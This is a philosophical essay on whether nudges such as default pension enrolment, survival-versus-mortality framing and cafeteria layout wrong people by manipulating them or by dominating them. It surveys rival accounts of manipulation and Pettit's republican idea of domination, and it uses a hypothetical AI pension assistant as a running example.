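# Manipulation and Domination as Distinct Wrongs in Nudging

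## Nudges and the two objections made to them

A nudge is a deliberate change in how options are presented that predictably steers people's choices without removing any option or significantly changing the incentives. For example, an employer nudges new staff by enrolling them in the pension scheme and letting them leave. Paying them to join or making membership compulsory would not be a nudge. The setting in which people choose, including the default, the order of the options and the wording, is called the choice architecture. The nudger is whoever designs the nudge, and the nudgee is the person whose choice it is meant to steer.

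The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous with their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments around the world took it up. Their definition was wider than the one above. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020) quotes it as covering "any aspect of the choice architecture" that predictably changes behaviour while leaving options and incentives more or less alone. Read literally, this includes arrangements that nobody designed. Schmidt and Engelen use the word only for deliberate designs and exclude merely giving information, whereas Sunstein's *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016) counts reminders, warnings and even a GPS as nudges. Since hardly anyone objects to a GPS, the narrower usage suits a discussion of what might be wrong with nudging.

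Critics object to much of the rest. They argue that nudges bypass people's reasoning, and that they give the nudger a power over people that those people do not control. Critics often make both objections.

### Three standard cases

Automatic pension enrolment is the best-known nudge. In the early 2000s, most American workplace savings plans required new employees to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer enrols everyone who does not opt out. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) cites a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which this switch raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. Britain has applied the policy nationwide. Nine in ten eligible employees there were saving in 2025, and about 11–12% of new savers opted out, according to official figures reported in the trade publication Pensions Age (*AE-eligible workplace pension participation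 reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*).

The effect on what people accumulate over the years is much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic savings policies, comparing some 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with 56,000 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Workers who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster and closed much of the gap, and people who left their jobs cashed out 42% of their balances. Some plans also increased the contribution rate every year by default, but in a wider sample of 21 such plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third.

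The second case comes from medicine. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told some how many patients would live and others how many would die, using the same underlying figures. Of those given the survival wording, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those given the mortality wording. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a far bigger gap, 81% against 20%. The wording also affected students of medicine and statistics.

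Macchi and Zulato then investigated why. The mortality version gave running totals of deaths among 100 surgical patients, with 10 during treatment, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Students added these together, and one complained of getting 108 deaths among 100 patients. When the researchers wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead, the framing effect disappeared. So at least part of what had looked like a deep-seated dread of the word "die" was a misreading that clearer wording could prevent. This matters when judging how the wording affects a patient's reasoning, because confusing people is different from playing on their fears.

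The third case is food. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz imagine a director of school catering who finds that what children eat depends on where she displays it. Putting apples at eye level and crisps out of easy reach nudges children towards apples, because people notice what is conspicuous. The effect is modest. Schmidt and Engelen remark that a 10% rise in apple consumption would count as a success, with most diners ignoring the nudge. In a survey by Hagman and colleagues, which Sunstein discusses, 83% of Swedes and 76% of Americans found a redesigned staff cafeteria acceptable. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted opt-out organ donation or a carbon charge added to air fares by default, and Sunstein suspects that they dislike seeing their own inertia used against them.

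### One essay, two complaints

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch were among the first philosophers to criticize nudging, in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They compare two things an employer might do. She might set up a voluntary pension plan, which gives her staff an option they lacked. Or, knowing that people make poor decisions about saving, she might design the plan around that weakness so that they contribute more. Hausman and Welch grant that the second approach leaves employees virtually as free as before in what they can choose. But what the employees do now reflects the employer's tactics as well as their own view of the alternatives. Hausman and Welch describe this as a loss of autonomy, meaning people's control over "their own evaluations and deliberation".

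Hausman and Welch also imagine a government getting people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during prime-time television. This might be a greater threat to liberty than punishing drivers who do not wear seat belts, since a driver who buckles up under protest has at least chosen to do so. They give two reasons: the message threatens people's control over their own evaluation, and the technique "is so open to abuse". These reasons are separate, because openness to abuse depends on what whoever runs the broadcasts could do later, and it would remain even if this message did not weaken anyone's capacity to evaluate or affect them in any other way.

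Hausman and Welch's own concessions further separate the two complaints. The position of the dishes in a cafeteria sways some diners whether or not anybody planned it. In such cases, they accept that a planned layout arguably leaves the choice no less the diner's own, because much the same weakness would have been at work anyway. But they insist that even then, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another." The example therefore removes most of the force of the complaint about evaluation without weakening the complaint about imposed will.

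It helps, then, to ask both how a nudge influences a person and who controls the power to use it.

Objecting to how a nudge influences someone amounts to a charge of manipulation. Philosophers defend several rival accounts of manipulation, but a working definition is influence on a particular occasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. An objection to how the power to nudge is controlled is a complaint about domination. In the sense that the philosopher Philip Pettit has made standard, a person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere in her choices and she does not control that power, whether or not the agent uses it. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls this "alien control". He notes that Hausman and Welch do not write about it explicitly, but he thinks their talk of one agent's will and another's implies it.

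Different evidence bears on each question, which is a practical reason for keeping them apart. Macchi and Zulato's experiments show a good deal about how a mortality table affects its readers, and the results would be the same whoever had drawn up the table. To find out who controls the wording, one would have to ask the hospital who writes the leaflets, who can make the writers change the text, and whether patients have any say. The answers would not show whether readers add the column up wrongly.

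### Options stay open, and some design is inevitable

Defenders of nudging have two stock replies, both in Thaler and Sunstein's 2003 article. One is that nudges leave people free to choose. Automatic enrolment forces nobody to save, so even a libertarian should not object to it. More than a decade later, Sunstein still argued that people keep their agency because they keep their options, and that anyone worried about agency should worry first about mandates and bans.

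The reply has some force on the question of influence. People do use their freedom to refuse, as the low take-up of automatic contribution increases shows, and a default that most employees turn down has hardly replaced their judgement. The reply is weaker for those who stay, because their freedom to opt out doesn't show why they stayed. Some looked at the plan and liked it, and others never opened the letter. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a planner might favour whichever arrangement produces the fewest opt-outs, because more people are satisfied enough to leave it alone. But in the same article they say that inertia is perhaps the main reason defaults stick. If so, staying is poor evidence of satisfaction.

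The reply also only partly settles the question of power. The right to opt out limits what an employer can achieve with any one default. But an employee who opts out gains no say over the next default or the letter announcing it, and her employer can keep redesigning the form for as long as he likes. Schmidt, who supports nudging by governments under the right conditions, thinks its proponents have missed this. He argues that pointing to freedom of choice does not dispel worries about relations in which officials can impose their will on citizens.

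The other stock reply is that some choice architecture is inevitable. The cafeteria director has to put the food somewhere. She can arrange it to make her customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, and Thaler and Sunstein ask who would recommend anything but the first. A longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler 2003), adds a fourth option, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that if the order of the dishes changes what people pick, there may be no settled preference for the director to copy. Pension plans likewise need some rule for employees who do nothing. Requiring everyone to decide is also a design choice, and one that many employees would rather their employer had not made. Sunstein and Thaler therefore call the anti-paternalist position "a literal nonstarter".

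The argument that choice architecture is inevitable decisively answers anyone who wants a world without it. Hausman and Welch concede that where shaping people's choices is unavoidable, it must be permissible. But the argument shows only that options will reach people in some arrangement, and the critics object specifically to arrangements that one person designs to influence another. The cafeteria director could lay the food out at random. Thaler and Sunstein reject that option because her customers would eat worse. Perhaps they would, but that is an argument from welfare, not inevitability. The wide definition of a nudge makes it easy to slip from one argument to the other, because it covers both accidental and calculated layouts.

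The difference between a designed layout and an accidental one matters for both questions. A designer can fit her layout to weaknesses she has studied, while an accidental layout fits them only by luck. With a designer, there is also somebody who holds the power. The director may impose her will on the diners by moving the puddings behind a pillar, but nobody does so if the pillar just happens to hide them. Schmidt likewise says that only intentional nudges can impose one person's will on another.

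Defenders can make a better version of the argument. Schmidt and Engelen point out that companies and marketers already deliberately design much of the choice architecture people meet every day. The realistic alternative to a public nudge is therefore often a private one. A director who has learned that position matters also cannot unlearn it. This is a problem for critics who want to stop governments from nudging and assume that people will then choose uninfluenced. It doesn't excuse any nudger, public or private, from the questions about influence and power, and if anything it adds to the number of nudgers who should face them.

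### The pension assistant

A single product can use all three standard techniques. For example, a woman might let an AI assistant manage her pension contributions. When her pay goes up each year, the assistant fills in a new contribution rate, which takes effect unless she changes it. The app shows her a list of possible rates, with the one the assistant has calculated to be best for her at the top. Advice next to the list might say that the higher of two rates would bring her £90 a month more in retirement, or that the lower would leave her £90 a month short. She can pick any rate on the list at any time, free of charge. The assistant sets the default, orders the options and words the advice to raise her welfare, and we can suppose that it does this well.

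The assistant's maker, the company that trains it, can change how it behaves. With one update the maker could raise the default rate, reorder the list or make the advice emphasize losses, for her and every other customer. Suppose the maker has so far never made a change that left her worse off.

Both standard defences of nudging are true in her case. She can choose any rate, and some rate has to apply if she does nothing. Neither fact establishes whether she saves more because she has weighed the advice or because she has never read it. Nor does either establish whether she, or anyone acting for her, could stop the maker from changing the advice tomorrow.

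## The manipulation objection: the wrong lies in how the influence works

Suppose the woman with the pension assistant never opens the app. Her contributions still go up each year. If the assistant had filled in a rate two points lower, she would now be paying that without objecting. The rate may be excellent, but nothing she has seen in it explains why she pays it.

Her case shows the manipulation objection at its strongest. Someone predicted that she would do nothing and designed the form around that. A surgeon does much the same if she quotes survival rates because more patients then agree to the operation. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom Gorin (2014) quotes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", whether or not those reasons justify anything. Critics of nudging object that this treats people like machines. They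 argue that a person can think about her own pension, and that an employer who respects her gives her reasons to consider.

The objection applies even when manipulation does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative trick to stop her. Most people would forgive him, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it that stronger reasons may override. Massimo Renzo, whose work the entry discusses, explains why good intentions do not remove that moral reason. Someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still hasn't let you decide whether or how to pursue it. An employer therefore can't answer the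 objection by pointing to employees' pension balances, though large enough balances might still justify the nudge.

The hard part is saying which influences are manipulative. People often influence one another without giving reasons, and nobody minds most of it. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) gives the examples of smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service and dressing smartly for a job interview. A critic of nudging needs an account of manipulation that includes some defaults and frames but excludes everyday influences like these.

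### Bypassing reason

On the most popular account, manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. This account fits the subliminal toothbrushing broadcast that Hausman and Welch imagined, since viewers can never consider the message. But few real influences work like that. Guilt trips and exaggerated sales pitches affect people who are thinking, so a strict reading of "bypass" excludes these tactics. On a loose reading, any influence other than rational argument bypasses reason, so smiling, wearing a suit, and showing graphic films about the dangers of texting while driving all count as manipulation.

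Adding "subvert" should fill the gap, and Gorin considers several meanings it could have. One is that manipulators actively disturb people's thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But manipulators can also exploit an existing weakness without disturbing the person's thinking. In Gorin's example, Dr Rasmussin does not intend to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient with months to live. She insists on it, and he would rather not tell her his real opinion. So he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% survive. She finds this too risky and "refuses".

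Dr Rasmussin does at least stop his patient from reasoning her way to what she wants, so perhaps that is what subverting means. Gorin answers with a counterexample in which a man named Jacques believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, brings him the best available arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. James did not stop Jacques from reasoning well by his own standards. A defender of the account can reply that those standards were bad, and that reason is supposed to lead people to what they really ought to do.

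Gorin therefore constructs cases in which the manipulator gives people good reasons. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin argues that if you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. In Global Warming, a presidential candidate cares only about cutting emissions. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins, mostly with the votes of people who oppose her climate plans. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support her.

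Trust Me is a clearer case than the candidate's, because her voters might have changed their minds if they had known her priorities. The man in Trust Me gave good advice and never told the lie, so his listener had no reason to distrust him. His influence still looks manipulative because he would have given bad advice just as readily if it had won more trust. The case is a problem for the working definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits reasoning "instead of engaging it", because the man exploits his listener's reasoning by engaging it. It also undermines a defence of nudges that consist only of true information, because people can manipulate with the truth.

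### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also fits framing well, since a patient who hears that 90% survive usually has no idea that hearing that 10% die would have worried her more.

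However, some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike keeps telling her that if she goes, he and her mother will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Guilt trips like this can be obvious to everyone involved. Klenk also describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works but still starts to wonder about having children.

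Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, then on this account the salesman has not manipulated him, even though the salesman behaved just as he would have with a more gullible customer. Klenk fears that governments would conclude from this that they should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This argument is weaker than his examples, because a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone either, and we still blame him for trying. But the examples are enough to show that manipulation need not be hidden.

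Robert Noggle compares manipulation to lying. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and a manipulator may also try to give her an unsuitable desire or emotion. Noggle's norms for these states include that fear should fit the danger and that attention should go to what matters for the choice. In 1996 he defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms", where the norms are the ones the manipulator himself accepts for her. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with suspicions he knows to be baseless, is a clear example. Cohen considers this perhaps the most compelling view in the literature, because it can separate harmless non-rational influence from the harmful kind. The test is whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position as a decision-maker. For example, a film improves a reckless driver's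 position if it makes him as afraid as he should be.

Nudgers who mean well are a problem for Noggle's account of manipulation as trickery. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager is not trying to give anyone a false belief or a bad desire. He wants the pupils to eat salad and would be glad if they did so for good reasons. He arguably directs their attention by shelf height, which is no reason to eat anything, but that is a side effect of his plan, and trickery has to be intended. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle writes that nudges which benefit people may still be undesirable on balance if they involve manipulation that undermines autonomy. Yet his definition makes it hard to see how such a nudge could be manipulative.

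Peer pressure and nagging cause similar difficulties, since they can influence people without tricking them. In a 2025 book, Noggle widens the account so that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this view, people who give in to pressure mistakenly act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works that way. It is also unclear whether the wider account helps with the cafeteria, since a pupil who takes the salad may have made no mistake.

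### Careless influence and honest reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will reveal to her any reasons she has for doing so. He compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting, which is talking without caring whether what one says is true. A careless influencer may still use a good argument because it works, as the man in Trust Me does.

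Klenk applies this to nudging. He writes that well-meaning choice architects care whether people have reasons to do what the nudge encourages, but not whether the nudge shows people those reasons, because other methods are more effective. This comes closest to the complaint about the pension default, that nobody tried to help the employee see why she should save.

The drawback is that the smile at the clerk now looks manipulative too, since few people smile in order to reveal reasons. Klenk can accept this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. Lovers manipulate each other, and parents manipulate small children, often innocently. Manipulation is wrong where the situation calls for persuasion. So a critic of nudging who relies on this definition must also show that a pension form or a cafeteria calls for persuasion.

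Klenk's account may also miss some cases. Cohen describes Michael, who has excellent career advice for Rachel and intends to follow it himself. He has noticed that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice in a flat, unenthusiastic voice to keep her from guessing his plans and rejecting it. Cohen counts this as manipulation and uses the example against a definition of Gorin's. It is a problem for Klenk as well, because Michael chose his manner so that Rachel would respond to the reasons. The objection is weaker if Michael was merely being tactful.

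The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea instead define influence that is not manipulative, which has to meet two conditions. First, the influencer must herself regard the reasons she offers as suitable reasons for the conclusion, even if other considerations outweigh them in her own case. Second, she must intend to give true and relevant information and not to hide anything that bears on her intentions. A tax office that tells late payers that nine in ten people pay on time can meet both conditions if its officials believe the figure and think it a good reason to pay. James fails the first because he doesn't think that God's non-existence is a reason for Jacques to die.

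Many nudges, such as shelf arrangements and defaults, offer people no reasons, and Dowding and Oprea count them as manipulative to some degree. To judge how manipulative a nudge is, they propose a hypothetical disclosure test. One imagines the nudger honestly explaining what she was doing and why, and asks how embarrassed she would be. A cafeteria could comfortably announce that it puts healthy food at eye level because people tend to take what they see there and it wants them to eat well. A supermarket would be more reluctant to announce that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder. One also considers the reaction of the nudgee, who would probably not feel manipulated if she agreed with the reasons.

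If the nudger actually makes the statement and means it, the nudge is no longer manipulative. Dowding and Oprea suggest that this happens in Singapore, where the government writes to people over 21 to tell them that they are organ donors by default and why. The nudge is still manipulative if the nudgee has to find this out on her own.

The disclosure test relies on embarrassment, so it works poorly on people who feel no shame. An older rule of Thaler and Sunstein's allows governments to use only policies they could defend in public. Dowding and Oprea note the criticism that some governments are comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. Those governments would also pass the disclosure test, at least if no one consulted their citizens. The conditions also seem too lenient about open pressure. Mike sincerely believes that his fear is a good reason for his daughter Janice to stay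 at home, and he hides nothing from her. He meets both conditions, so anyone who thinks he manipulated her needs another account of manipulation.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows how the five accounts apply to the three standard nudges if each nudger believes the choice she encourages is the better one.

| Is it manipulation? | Pension default | Surgery frame | Eye-level food |
|---|---|---|---|
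| Bypassing reason | Yes, for employees who never consider the plan | Yes, if the wording decides the matter | Yes, if diners simply take what they notice |
| Hidden influence | No, if a letter plainly announces the default | Yes | Yes, unless diners know that position matters |
| Trickery | No | Only if the surgeon thinks the wording misleads | No |
| Careless influence | Yes, if the employer chose it only because it works | Yes, if the surgeon wanted consent more than understanding | Yes |
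| Dowding and Oprea | Mildly, until the employer explains it | Only if the surgeon hides something she thinks relevant | Mildly, until a sign explains it |

Accounts of manipulation disagree most about the pension default. Suppose an employer writes to employees to tell them that they are in the scheme and how to leave it. The employer hides nothing and tricks no one, but gives them no reason to save. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the employer only had to be open or also had to help employees understand the choice.

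For the surgery frame, it matters exactly what confuses patients. Macchi and Zulato found that much of the alarm at their mortality table came from people adding together figures that were already running totals. A surgeon who avoids that table because patients misread it is helping them understand, and neither Noggle nor Klenk would call her a manipulator. Another surgeon might use the same words because more patients then sign. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what each would do if a clearer leaflet led fewer patients to agree.

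Two surgeons can thus say the same thing to the same patient while only one of them manipulates the patient. On the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts, an investigator would mainly study patients. On the other accounts, she would have to find out what the surgeon intended or cared about. This is also why philosophers disagree about whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone.

Klenk's account is the most useful of the five to critics of nudging, because a nudger can care a great deal about people's welfare and still be careless about their reasons. Critics can therefore accuse the well-meaning employer of manipulation, though the account does not yet show that he has done something wrong.

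### Is following a default a failure to reason?

So far, the objection has rested on the idea that people go along with defaults without really thinking. Proponents of nudging often agree. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, points out that Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* compares ordinary choosers to Homer Simpson. But on the ecological view of rationality, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the environment where a person uses it, given the time and information she has. She doesn't have to weigh everything, and usually she couldn't.

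Simple rules can do surprisingly well by this standard. One is to count the points for and against each option, weighting every point equally. Parmer cites research in which this tally predicts the quality of options better than multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, when the options have many features that tend to go together. Another rule is to do nothing if you lack the information to make an informed choice, which is a good rule when an expert has set the default as an implicit recommendation. An employee who knows little about pensions, and has grounds to trust whoever designed the plan, may do better by staying in it than by working out a contribution rate herself.

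Parmer adds that a good reasoner must be able to drop a rule when it doesn't fit. If someone who normally trusts experts hears one on television deny that smoking causes cancer, she should stop believing him once she suspects that a cigarette company pays his salary. Likewise, an employee should be able to leave the default if she learns that the plan's designer earns a commission on it. As far as Parmer knows, nobody has directly tested whether a nudge stops influencing people when they have reasons to choose otherwise. If it turned out not to, the original objection would be much stronger.

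The person must also be able to endorse the rule. Candidates at the top of a ballot tend to gain votes, and some voters may in effect be following the rule of choosing whoever comes first. Most of them would deny that being listed first is a reason to vote for anyone. Even if the best candidates happened to come first, those voters would not be reasoning well.

This answer works only for some employees. On Parmer's analysis, a person's judgement that she doesn't know enough to choose triggers the do-nothing rule. Someone who looked at the plan, felt unable to assess it and trusted her employer has followed the rule. The woman who never opened the app made no such judgement and stayed enrolled through inertia. Both look the same in the enrolment figures, so a high enrolment rate is not evidence that people are sensibly deferring to experts.

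People can be manipulated even when they reason well. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. His customers take the first snack that is good enough, which is a reasonable way to buy a snack. They could walk on, but they see no reason to. The grocer relies on their reasoning, without impairing it, to get them to buy the worse snack. Parmer calls this objectionable manipulation because it exploits people's self-guidance, their ability to direct their actions by their own view of what they have reason to do.

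The grocer uses shelves as the man in Trust Me uses advice. Both rely on people reasoning properly, and both have a purpose of their own. The ecological view therefore defeats the claim that nudges must make people reason badly, but it doesn't show that every nudger is blameless. It helps most when the default is good and the person who set it is trustworthy. The grocer's customers had better reason to choose other snacks, whereas an employee in a well-designed pension plan may have no better reason to choose anything other than the default. If nudging her is still wrong, it must be for the reason Renzo gives, that somebody else decided how she would pursue her own ends.

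### The mere substitution defence

The other main reply to the objection grows out of the point that some choice architecture is inevitable. If something has to be at eye level, a nudger who puts apples there only replaces one influence with another. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets this out as an argument with two premises:

1. All the influences that a nudge exerts on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
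2. An intervention does not wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.

It follows that the nudge does not wrong anyone. This conclusion depends on what counts as a difference in kind. An influence that starts on a Tuesday differs from one that starts on a Wednesday, but not in a way that matters. Douglas assumes, generously to the defenders, that two influences differ in kind only if the new one is more morally problematic than the old one.

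He then asks us to imagine a cafeteria that sprays the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for flavours that vegetables usually have. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use it, but the staff do nothing to draw attention to it. Some customers eat more healthily as a result. Many people would say that the cafeteria has wronged these customers.

Yet the defence seems to cover the spray as well. Chemistry already influences everyone's choices. A hormone in the brain affects how thirsty we are, low blood sugar makes us hungry and impatient, and pregnancy can bring cravings. The staff have merely replaced some chemical influences with others. They did so on purpose, and the new influences push customers towards different food, but both points also apply to putting apples at eye level. Defenders of nudging have to say that these differences don't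 matter for the apples, and it's hard to see why they should matter only for the spray.

Defenders might say that a drug has a stronger effect than a shelf arrangement, or feels different. Douglas replies that we can imagine a spray as weak as we like, and that nudges also differ a little in strength and feel from what they replace. A better reply for defenders is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. Douglas agrees that nudges do not violate bodily integrity as we ordinarily understand it. But the right to bodily integrity probably rests on something deeper, such as a right to govern oneself, and critics say that nudges violate that deeper right. Defenders usually answer that people know such nudges are in use, can easily avoid them and are not having any irrationality exploited, but all of this could also be true of the spray.

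This leaves defenders with uncomfortable options. They can accept that the spray wrongs nobody, or concede that some ordinary nudges wrong people. They can look for a better account of what is special about the body. Douglas considers this the most promising option, though nobody has yet worked out such an account. Or they can insist that the two cases simply differ, but then they have no argument to offer anyone who disagrees.

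Anyone who sees nothing wrong with the spray is free to keep the defence. For everyone else, the second premise is the natural one to give up, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it look doubtful without involving any chemicals. Passengers on a packed underground train are bound to bump into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that he will be late for his interview. The rival would have been bumped anyway, but Jones has still wronged him. The example shows only that the cafeteria director can't excuse herself by saying that something was going to influence her customers anyway. It doesn't show that she wrongs them, because she means well and Jones meant harm.

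### Two reasons why it might be wrong

The objection that nudging can be manipulative needs an account of why manipulation is wrong. The philosopher Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct wrong, but most writers think it is, including Sunstein, who has defended nudging. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two grounds. For Kantians, manipulation is wrong for much the same reasons as lying: it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, object that manipulators replace people's own choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about what those people need.

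Both the welfarist and the Kantian can object to a careless employer. His default contribution rate may suit the average employee but be quite wrong for one who is paying off an expensive loan, and it also keeps her from thinking about the question. The two objections differ more as the nudger learns more. An assistant that can see the employee's payslips, debts and spending may be a better judge of her contribution rate than she is, which leaves the welfarist with much less to object to. The Kantian's objection is unchanged, because the nudge still keeps her from thinking about the question, even if the assistant would pick a better rate.

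## The domination objection: the wrong lies in who controls the power

The domination objection concerns the nudger's standing power to set the default. She can do a good deal to answer the charge of manipulation by explaining the default, rewording the advice or giving people reasons to save, but she still sets the default and can set a different one next year.

The objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which takes its name from ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Romans contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Modern republicans likewise understand freedom as the absence of domination, not merely of interference.

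### Pettit's definition, part by part

Pettit defines domination as a power to interfere in someone's choice when that person does not control the power. Schmidt quotes this definition from a 2012 book.

Only an agent can dominate people, whether that agent is an individual, a company or a government. Bad weather can ruin someone's plans, but it doesn't dominate her. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that agents must know about their power, because someone who doesn't realize that she could interfere isn't really able to. So an employer who doesn't know that defaults affect saving has no power over her staff through the enrolment form. She may gain that power once she reads the research, even if she doesn't change the form.

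Not everyone agrees that domination needs an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouses where software assigns the work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind, and workers typically cannot contest its decisions. The usual republican answer to such cases is that agents dominate through systems, so here the company would be dominating its workers through the software.

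An agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first three with a bicycle. If you run over my bicycle, you remove my option of riding it. If you slash a tyre, you replace that option with riding it after a repair. If you convince me that only idiots cycle, you misrepresent the option. For Pettit, misrepresentation includes both deceiving people and manipulating how they perceive or understand an option.

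This list is a problem for critics of nudging. Automatic enrolment removes no option and adds almost no burden to any, and an employer who describes it honestly in a letter misrepresents nothing. Such an employer has arguably not interfered by Pettit's list. Schmidt notes that Pettit himself approves of nudging as long as it is not unduly manipulative or deceptive.

Schmidt avoids the difficulty by defining alien control more broadly, as an uncontrolled power to influence someone's life. This definition includes defaults, but it may include too much. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that naturally persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings, and hardly anyone wants the state to make people less persuasive.

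Critics of nudging do not need the broader definition, because few nudgers have only the power to set honest defaults. Whoever writes the letter about the pension plan could write a misleading one, and whoever designs the form could make the opt-out box hard to find. Both are kinds of interference that Pettit himself lists. An employer has the power to do these things even if she never does them, unless something prevents her.

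Finally, Pettit allows that any domination of a choice may be bad to some extent, but he thinks it becomes clearly objectionable when it affects what he calls the basic liberties. In a modern society these include managing one's own affairs, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. By Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. Deciding how much to save for old age looks like part of managing one's own affairs, whereas choosing a seat in a café does not.

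### The kind master and the candy cabinet

The definition has two consequences that separate it from the more familiar idea of freedom as being left alone.

A power can dominate people even if nobody uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave meets no obstacles, but only because his master is in a good mood or cannot be bothered to impose any. Pettit gives a modern equivalent, in which an employer could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. On the liberal view that only actual constraints reduce freedom, she is free to speak. Pettit says she speaks with permission, and that her employer is still ultimately in charge.

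A promise to behave well therefore does not end domination. In his 2012 book, Pettit required external checks that remove the option of interfering, replace it, or keep the powerful from considering it. He would accept an inner restraint only if it was as disabling as a deep neurosis. The maker of the pension assistant has never made a change that left its customer worse off. On this view, that record is good evidence of the maker's intentions, but it makes her no less dependent on those intentions staying the same.

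Some critics think it too severe to count the mere ability to interfere as domination. Anyone who nurses a frail relative could push him down the stairs, and it seems perverse to call every devoted carer a dominator. Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference. Republicans can reply that a carer dominates only if she could harm her relative without risking punishment. Laws against abuse create that risk, even though they don't make abuse physically impossible.

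Friedman's alternative also has a drawback. M. Victoria Costa, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers women who avoid interference by charming or placating the men who could interfere with them. If only actual or attempted interference counted as domination, a wife who succeeded would not be dominated, even though she had arranged her life around her husband's power. Something similar could be true of an employee who never questions the pension plan because she doesn't want to annoy whoever runs it.

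The other consequence is that someone can interfere with you without dominating you. In an example Schmidt adapts from Pettit, you want to eat less sugar, so you give your partner the key to your candy cabinet, on the understanding that you can have it back at 24 hours' notice. Your partner now keeps you from eating candy on impulse, but does so on your terms and only for as long as you want, and so imposes only your own will on you.

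Schmidt then changes the case to involve nudging. Someone asks her partner to serve dinner on smaller plates and to leave fruit within easy reach. The partner is nudging her, and on some nights she may not notice the plates. Yet the partner does not dominate her, because she can call off the arrangement. A republican therefore has no objection to nudging as such.

### What counts as control

The cabinet raises the question of how much the owner has to do to stay in control. Pettit distinguishes three kinds of control, using the example of a horse and rider. A rider who pulls on one rein to turn the horse has active control. If the horse is already going where she wants, she can leave the reins alone, but she would pull on them if it strayed. This is virtual control. If she does not mind where she goes, she can let the horse wander and still have reserve control, as long as she could steer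 if she came to prefer a direction.

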